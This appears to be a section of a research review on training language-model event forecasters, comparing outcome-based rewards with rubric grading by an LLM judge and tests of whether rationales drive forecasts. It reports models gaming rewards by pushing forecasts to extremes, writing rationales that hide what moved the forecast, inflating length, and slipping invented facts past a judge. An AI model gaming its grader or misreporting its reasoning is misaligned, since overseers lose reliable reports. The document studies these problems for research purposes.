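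Using the Brier score itself as the reward would help here, but not with leaks. The balanced rationale has an expected score of 0.21, which is better than the 95% story's 0.27, but this advantage appears only on average. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns that when similar questions are scarce, a model can raise its reward by moving its forecasts towards 0% or 100%, whether or not its evidence supports that confidence.

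In their August 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues warn that single outcomes can produce rationales that explain the result. They first describe this mechanism as a possibility and cite no evidence for it. When they return to the subject, they cite Singh and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games.

When Singh and colleagues rewarded the model according to who won each game, training turned its reasoning into "incoherent arguments". A rationalization of the outcome would instead be coherent and lean towards the result. The experiment therefore shows that a noisy reward can ruin reasoning, while the survey's more specific warning remains a reasonable hypothesis.

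Their two remedies are still relevant. They replaced the single result with the share of past games that teams had won from similar positions, which removes most of the luck that gets confident stories rewarded. This requires many comparable situations, which are available for football but not for elections. They also masked the gradient so that the reward acted on the final probability and not on the reasoning before it. The reasoning stayed intact, and the forecasts followed from it. But with the mask, the reward can't select better arguments either, which is the main thing developers hope to gain by selecting on outcomes.

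### Changing the evidence or the argument

Researchers can't tell these faults apart by accuracy. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes this point about models that predict people's risky choices, where a text that helps with prediction may still be an "outcome-conditioned rationalization". Researchers have to change something and see what else changes.

| Test | After-the-fact | Leaked | One-sided |
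|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or alter an important article | Forecast can move while the argument stays the same | Forecast stays near the outcome | Forecast and argument move together |
| Replace the argument | Forecast stays | Forecast stays near the outcome | Forecast follows the new argument |
| Switch to questions the model can't know | Little change in score | Much worse score | Little change in score |

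In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran the first test on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained with reinforcement learning to make forecasts. The model answers the OpenForecaster team's open-ended questions and gives a confidence level for each answer.

The researchers removed one news article at a time, 1,303 times. In 460 cases, the model's stated confidence moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the article apparently affected the forecast but not the reasoning, which changed no more than it would have if the model had answered the same prompt again.

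The 23% may be too high, because it relies on comparing averages of only three answers each. If repeated answers vary by 8 percentage points, as the Opus agent's forecasts did in FutureSearch's study, two such averages will differ by more than 5 points about 44% of the time by chance. When the difference is due to chance, the article had no influence for the rationale to hide. The researchers also measured changes in the text by word and character overlap, which could miss a small edit that reverses a conclusion.

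They then added a fake article to each of 489 prompts. The model relied on the false evidence and cited it in 81.2% of cases. In 14.7%, it mentioned the article but did not rely on it, and in only 2.5% did it rely on the article without mentioning it. So the rationales usually disclosed new evidence that moved the forecast. The main fault was that the model treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence.

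In a third experiment, the family's 32-billion-parameter model answered immediately, without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, its answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. Its confidence with and without reasoning was also nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.90 across questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time.

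Sarfati and colleagues conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins. A rationale can still be accurate, since a model may take in the decisive article while reading the prompt and then correctly name it as the reason. Xu and colleagues likewise caution against treating every such text as a rationalization. But if the model would usually have given the same answer without the argument, the answer's score is weak evidence about the argument, and outcome-based training still rewards or penalizes every sentence of it.

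The model's internal activity tracked changes in its stated confidence more closely than its written reasoning did. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to estimate whether an answer would be correct. The probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with the changes in confidence, compared with 0.22 for changes in the reasoning. In the 107 cases where the text hadn't changed, the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

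*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) describes a related test in which a model forecasts from the question alone, then again at a later date with a piece of news from that date. Comparing the two forecasts removes much of the effect of the model's prior knowledge, but not all of it. A model that has memorized the outcome may start close to the answer and have little room to update. Xu and colleagues report that models update too little and inconsistently.

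Replacing the argument is a more direct test of whether it matters. *RFEval* (2026) does this for general reasoning tasks by inserting reasoning that points to a different conclusion. It counts a model's reasoning as faithful only if the insertion changes the later reasoning or the answer, and the reasoning and answer agree both before and after the insertion. In forecasting, researchers could take two rationales on the same question, one ending in 20% and the other in 60%, remove the numbers, swap the arguments, and have the model finish each one to see whether the forecasts follow the arguments.

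Nobody appears to have published this exchange for a model trained to forecast events. The nearest example is *TimeOmni-o1* (2026), which forecasts numerical series. GPT-5.4 rated how well each piece of reasoning supported the model's output for the same case, then for a random other case. The true pairs scored well above the random ones. A skilful rationalization would also pass this check, so the paper adds a second. It replaces a statement about the expected size of the values with each of five alternatives, from lowest to highest, and regenerates the forecast each time.

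The paper also argues that a rationalization would support wrong answers as strongly as right ones. That wouldn't work as a test for rationalization when events are uncertain, because an honest argument for 30% supports that number equally well whether or not the event happens.

Strict control of dates is still the best safeguard against leaks. Developers can train only on questions that opened after the model's cutoff, take articles from an archive frozen before the forecast date, and use each question once. To check that these controls work, they can use Li and colleagues' method and compare scores on questions whose outcomes might be in the model's training data with scores on questions whose outcomes can't be.

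Researchers would learn the most about outcome selection by running these tests on the same model before and after training. Sarfati and colleagues report the article tests only for the trained forecaster. Repeating them on Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, would show whether training on outcomes weakened the link between argument and forecast or the link was already that weak.

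## Grading the reasoning without the outcome

In process grading, a judge, usually another language model, scores the research and reasoning behind a forecast without learning the outcome. A well-argued 30% forecast gets the same grade whether or not the event happens. Developers therefore don't have to wait for a question to resolve before training on it. They can use questions that nobody can answer yet, which is the surest protection against a leaked answer.

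Chai and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters this way. They used 680 questions, some from prediction markets and some written by a model, that resolved only after training ended. The agent could search the live web during training because the answers did not exist yet.

### Marks for each stretch of research

Their agent works in segments. After finishing a line of inquiry, it updates a notebook with its current probabilities and reasons, its evidence, what it has searched for and what it still has to do. The system then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues with only the question and the notebook. GLM-5.2, another language model, grades each segment on five dimensions.

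| Dimension | What earns full marks |
|---|---|
| Search | Queries look for facts that could change the forecast, and stop when results repeat |
| Evidence | Sources are identifiable, current and about the right event; rumours carry little weight |
| Inference | Facts are separate from assumptions, and the main competing scenario gets a hearing |
| Probability | The number has a basis, such as a base rate, and moves in proportion to new evidence |
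| Record-keeping | The notebook keeps conflicting evidence and adds nothing that the research didn't find |

Each dimension has three criteria, marked 0, 1 or 2, so a segment can earn 30 marks. Write U for its marks divided by 30. The reward is

r = U if the segment has no critical violation, and r = −1 if it has one.

Critical violations include invented facts, a distorted notebook, forecasting the wrong event or date, and use of a leaked outcome.

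Suppose that in one segment on the OpenAI question, the agent searches the official filings, finds nothing, reads two reports about the company's preparations and lowers the forecast from 15% to 10%. The judge gives the segment 5 marks out of 6 for search, 5 for evidence, 4 for inference because the agent barely considers the possibility of an early filing, 5 for probability and 6 for record-keeping. The reward is 25/30, or 0.83. If the agent also cites a precedent it made up, the reward is −1, even if the forecast stays the same.

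The penalty is large enough to deter inventions that the judge has some chance of catching. Suppose an invention raises a segment's grade from 0.7 to 0.9 when the judge misses it. If the judge catches a share p of such inventions, the average reward for inventing is 0.9 − 1.9p, which exceeds 0.7 only when p is below about 11%.

However, the judge can't reliably catch inventions carried over in the notebook. It sees only the current segment and the notebook that segment started from, and it is told to accept that notebook as valid because the original sources may be gone. If the judge misses an invention when it enters the notebook, later segments and the final forecast can rely on it without penalty.

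### What the grades achieved

Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on research records for 1,646 questions. GLM-5.2 discarded records with made-up facts, claims that contradicted the sources, or the wrong events or dates. The accuracy of the final forecast played no part in the selection. The table gives Brier scores on 229 resolved ForecastBench questions and 126 short-term Polymarket questions. (The Polymarket scores for PPO and GRPO without segments follow from the published gaps to the market.)

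| Set-up | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| No segments, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| No segments, PPO on rubric grades | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| No segments, GRPO on rubric grades | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Segments, untrained | – | 0.193 |
| Segments, fine-tuned | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Segments, fine-tuned, then PPO on rubric grades | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Segments, fine-tuned, then GRPO on rubric grades | 0.176 | 0.160 |
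| Market price | – | 0.134 |

The best model beat every larger model in the comparison on both Brier scores. GLM-5.2, which graded that model's reasoning, had a Brier score of 0.174 on Polymarket when it forecast without segments. A judge can apparently help train a model that forecasts better than the judge does, perhaps because checking an argument is easier than finding one.

Rubric grades with PPO improved the fine-tuned model by 0.041 on ForecastBench, which is probably too much to be luck unless many of the questions were related. The improvement on Polymarket was 0.015, which is much weaker evidence, because luck could move the gap by about 0.02 in either direction if the two models' forecasts typically differed by 15 percentage points. Working in segments and the initial fine-tuning each contributed about twice as much on Polymarket as the rubric grades with PPO did.

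Market prices may account for part of the gain. Both tests include questions from prediction markets, the agents could search the web, and the rubric allows a market price as a basis for a probability. In one case, the GRPO model gave a 4% chance that a character would say "leprechaun" in a television episode. It then found that a main character was half leprechaun and that the market price for yes was high, and raised its forecast to 95%. The question resolved yes. Using the price was sensible, and the model disclosed it. But a forecaster who copied each price at the deadline would have beaten every model in the table, so a model could improve its scores by learning to look prices up. Blocking pages that show prices would show how much of the gain depends on them.

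In the same table, PPO without segments made the Polymarket forecasts worse. The score rose from 0.221 to 0.238, and the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50% fell from 69.8% to 65.1%. Chai and colleagues suggest that segments make the rubric more useful by giving the model feedback on shorter stretches of work. This could explain the PPO results, but segments made little difference to GRPO, which scored 0.162 without them and 0.160 with them. The same rubric therefore helped or hurt depending on the training algorithm, and with one result for each set-up, it is hard to tell how much of the difference was chance.

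### The missing comparison with outcomes

Chai and colleagues chose process grading because they consider outcomes too noisy to separate sound reasoning from lucky guesses. To support that choice, they would need to compare it with training the same model on outcomes, and neither their results nor their technical appendices include this comparison. They vary the research method, the fine-tuning and the training algorithm, but they always use the rubric as the reward for reinforcement learning. Their results therefore show that a model can improve without outcomes, but not that it improves more than it would with them.

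The experiment should be feasible because the training questions have since resolved. Researchers could start from the fine-tuned model, have it forecast a new set of open questions, and train one copy on rubric grades and another on Brier scores once the questions resolved. They should use more than 680 questions because outcomes are so noisy. Reviewers would then need to grade the reasoning of both copies without relying on the judge whose grades were used to train one of them.

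### Less noise, if the grades are right

Process grading also provides much more feedback per question. With four attempts at each question and about five segments per attempt, 680 questions yield roughly 13,000 grades but only 680 outcomes.

When a model is rewarded for its final result, an early segment gets credit or blame for everything that happens later, including the luck of the outcome. A grade given at the end of the segment excludes those later events. Chai and colleagues prove that if this grade equals the change in expected final reward during the segment, using it instead of the final reward reduces the variance of the segment's training update without changing the average update.

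That condition is demanding. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and an official document will show that the chance is really either 90% or 15%. An agent that reads the document and states the right probability can expect a Brier score of

0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.1275 = 0.105.

The 0.6 and 0.4 are the probabilities of the two findings. An agent that overlooks the document and stays at 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. To satisfy the theorem with a Brier reward, the judge would have to grade the careless segment 0.135 lower on average and not penalize a repeated search that cost nothing and left the forecast unchanged.

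The rubric instead lowers the grade by 0.067 for losing both marks on any criterion, whether the fault is a cluttered notebook or a badly overstated probability, so it could match the theorem's condition only by coincidence. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is a theoretical target, and show that an imperfect rubric still gives more accurate updates if its errors are small enough compared with the noise it removes. They don't measure those errors, but could do so by checking whether, among attempts at the same question, those with higher grades had better Brier scores once it resolved.

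The choice resembles the earlier one between outcomes and market prices. Luck in the outcomes averages out over many questions, but a judge's bias remains. If GLM-5.2 gives high grades to a certain kind of weak argument, the model will learn to write it from 13,000 grades.

Rubric grading avoids one problem with outcome training. Because the grades don't depend on how the question resolves, GRPO's division by the spread of rewards can't cause overconfidence in the way it did with outcomes.

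### Reasoning that only looks careful

A judge given only the text may reward reasoning that only looks careful. Xu and colleagues note that an agent can write a coherent argument and still reach a conclusion the argument doesn't support, and that this mismatch is especially hard to detect before the outcome is known.

The most direct evidence on forecasts comes from rationales written by people. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score 55,463 rationales from a 2011–2015 geopolitical forecasting tournament for 60 patterns, such as confirmation bias, extreme confidence and the use of statistics. They combined the patterns into one score, weighting each by how well it predicted accuracy.

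This score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts. Luck keeps any such correlation low. In a comparison across seasons, the score's correlation was 0.16, higher than the 0.13 for a forecaster's record from the previous season.

Human readers did worse than the model on the same tournament. Other forecasters had rated 5,190 rationales for usefulness, and their ratings correlated with accuracy at only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the model's score. The ratings correlated much more strongly with length, at 0.62, although length was essentially unrelated to accuracy. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast, but it hardly affected the ratings. In a later study with different questions and a simpler rating of helpfulness, people did slightly better than the model's score, with a correlation of 0.19 against 0.16. So people can recognize some good forecasts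 from the text, but how well seems to depend on the setting.

GPT-4o's grades were much better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones. From the bottom to the top of the lowest-graded third of rationales, the average Brier score relative to the crowd improved by 0.09, compared with 0.01 within the middle third and 0.02 within the top third. Rewarding a model for higher grades pushes it towards the top of the scale, where differences in grade are only weakly related to accuracy. A model trained on a judge's grades also learns to write whatever that judge grades highly, which the people in the tournament weren't trying to do.

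Research on other tasks suggests how easily this could happen. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models judged wrong answers with and without explanations. Judges accepted 36–39% of the answers they had themselves called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the explanation contained no support for the answer. Deliberately persuasive explanations worked no better than plain ones, so a model wouldn't need to learn to be persuasive. Two of the six proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more of the wrong answers when they came with explanations. Judges may be easier to mislead on open forecasting questions, which, unlike the questions in these tasks, don't yet have a correct answer to check against.

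Tone also affects verdicts, though the judging procedure can limit its effect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate sound more assertive shifted model judges' verdicts by 8–14 percentage points under the most susceptible procedure, but by at most 2 points under the least susceptible one.

Chai and colleagues prompt their judge not to reward length, self-praise or the rubric's own vocabulary. Still, the model's responses became 14% longer during reinforcement learning with PPO and 24% longer with GRPO. The extra text could be useful thinking, or it could just raise the judge's score.

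Polished rationales can also mislead the people who use the forecasts. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but their reliance on wrong predictions increased at least as much as their reliance on correct ones. Their decisions didn't become more accurate on average.

### Choosing a rubric by its record

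Using only criteria that have predicted accuracy in the past can help guard against rewarding style. UniPat AI (2026) does this in Echo, its forecasting system. Echo trains a model called EchoZ by grading its reasoning on questions that haven't resolved yet. The individual grades don't depend on outcomes, but outcomes do determine which rubric the judge uses.

Machine Heart's *Echo*, an article about the system, describes the search for rubrics. Language models propose criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. The system ranks forecasting models by these scores and compares this ranking with their Elo ranking, which comes from head-to-head contests on resolved questions. It revises the criteria separately for each subject until the two rankings agree as closely as possible. The politics rubric has 20 criteria, including one that rewards treating the absence of an expected event as evidence and another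 that rewards distinguishing what officials say from what they do.

These sound like good habits, but the method could also select bad criteria. UniPat AI's leaderboard has only 12 models. About one random ranking in a thousand would correlate with the true one at 0.8 or more, so a search through thousands of rubrics would find several that fit by chance. Testing the chosen rubric on models not used in the search would reveal whether it fit only by chance, but neither the company's announcement nor Machine Heart describes such a test.

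A rubric could also match the ranking of models because the better models share a style. If the strongest forecasters happen to write in numbered lists, a criterion that rewards lists will rank them highest. But training compares rationales from a single model, and adding a list to one of them wouldn't improve its forecast.

The Elo ranking may also have a fault. If a model wins a contest whenever its Brier score is lower, however small the difference, the ranking favours forecasts on the likelier side, as pairwise ranking does. Echo's scoring has an adjustable setting that might reduce this effect, but the published descriptions don't explain how it works. EchoZ came first on the company's leaderboard in March 2026, with 1034.2 points to 1032.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is weak evidence about the rubrics' effect, because the lead was small and the company reported no version trained without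 them.

Karvetski and colleagues' scoring provides better evidence that outcomes can help choose a rubric. They fitted their weights to one tournament and applied them unchanged to a study with different forecasters and questions, and the correlation with accuracy fell only from 0.19 to 0.16. But they tested the weights on people who weren't being trained on the score. Developers who use such a rubric as a reward would have to keep checking it against new outcomes, because the model may learn to imitate the signs of good reasoning without reasoning well.

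### Using the grade as a veto

Developers could instead select rationales by outcome and let a judge reject the unsound ones. The finding that low grades are more informative than high ones supports this approach.

In the earlier pool, half the rationales are sound, and an outcome filter passes 55% of the sound ones and 45% of the unsound ones. Suppose a judge rejects 60% of the unsound rationales and mistakenly rejects 10% of the sound ones, regardless of how their forecasts turned out.

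| Filter | Rationales kept | Sound share of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 50% | 55% |
| Judge only | 65% | 69% |
| Both | 34% | 73% |

With these numbers, most of the increase in the share of sound rationales comes from the judge. Adding the outcome filter raises that share by only 4 percentage points and discards almost half of the rationales the judge would have kept. The filter would help more if the judge were poor or if sound reasoning had a larger effect on forecasts.

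A veto can't bring back sound rationales whose forecasts turned out badly. It also doesn't correct a biased outcome filter, so a set of rationales that beat the crowd would still have forecasts that are too extreme. And it doesn't stop a shortcut that looks sound to the judge. If the judge rejected the shortcut in the earlier example no more often than sound reasoning, the shortcut would still make up 57% of the pool after 40 rounds.

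### Scoring the number and the text separately

A third design rewards the forecast with a proper score and the text with a grade. If developers simply add the two, the grade can distort the forecast, as a bonus for good explanations can. Suppose the grade rises steadily by s as the forecast goes from 0 to 1, and developers multiply it by a weight λ before adding it to the negative Brier score. The best forecast is then

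f = q + λs/2,

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, a grade that rises by just 0.02 for every 10 percentage points adds 10 points to the best forecast.

Developers could avoid this by applying each reward to a different part of the output. Singh and colleagues, in their work on football games, applied the outcome reward only to the final probability. A judge could grade the preceding text without seeing that probability. The proper score would then train the model to give an accurate probability after whatever argument it had written, and the grade would reward arguments that looked sound.

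But neither reward would depend on whether the argument supports the number. A model could write a balanced argument that supports about 50% and correctly forecast 10%, because it had learned that such events rarely happen. The argument and the forecast would both score well, but the argument would still mislead a customer about why the event was unlikely.

To catch arguments that don't support their forecasts, developers could remove the forecast, ask another model what probability the argument supports, and penalize the difference between the two numbers. This check would miss invented evidence that supports the forecast, so the judge would still have to verify the sources. It would also miss an error if the second model misread the argument in the same way as the first, because their numbers would agree.
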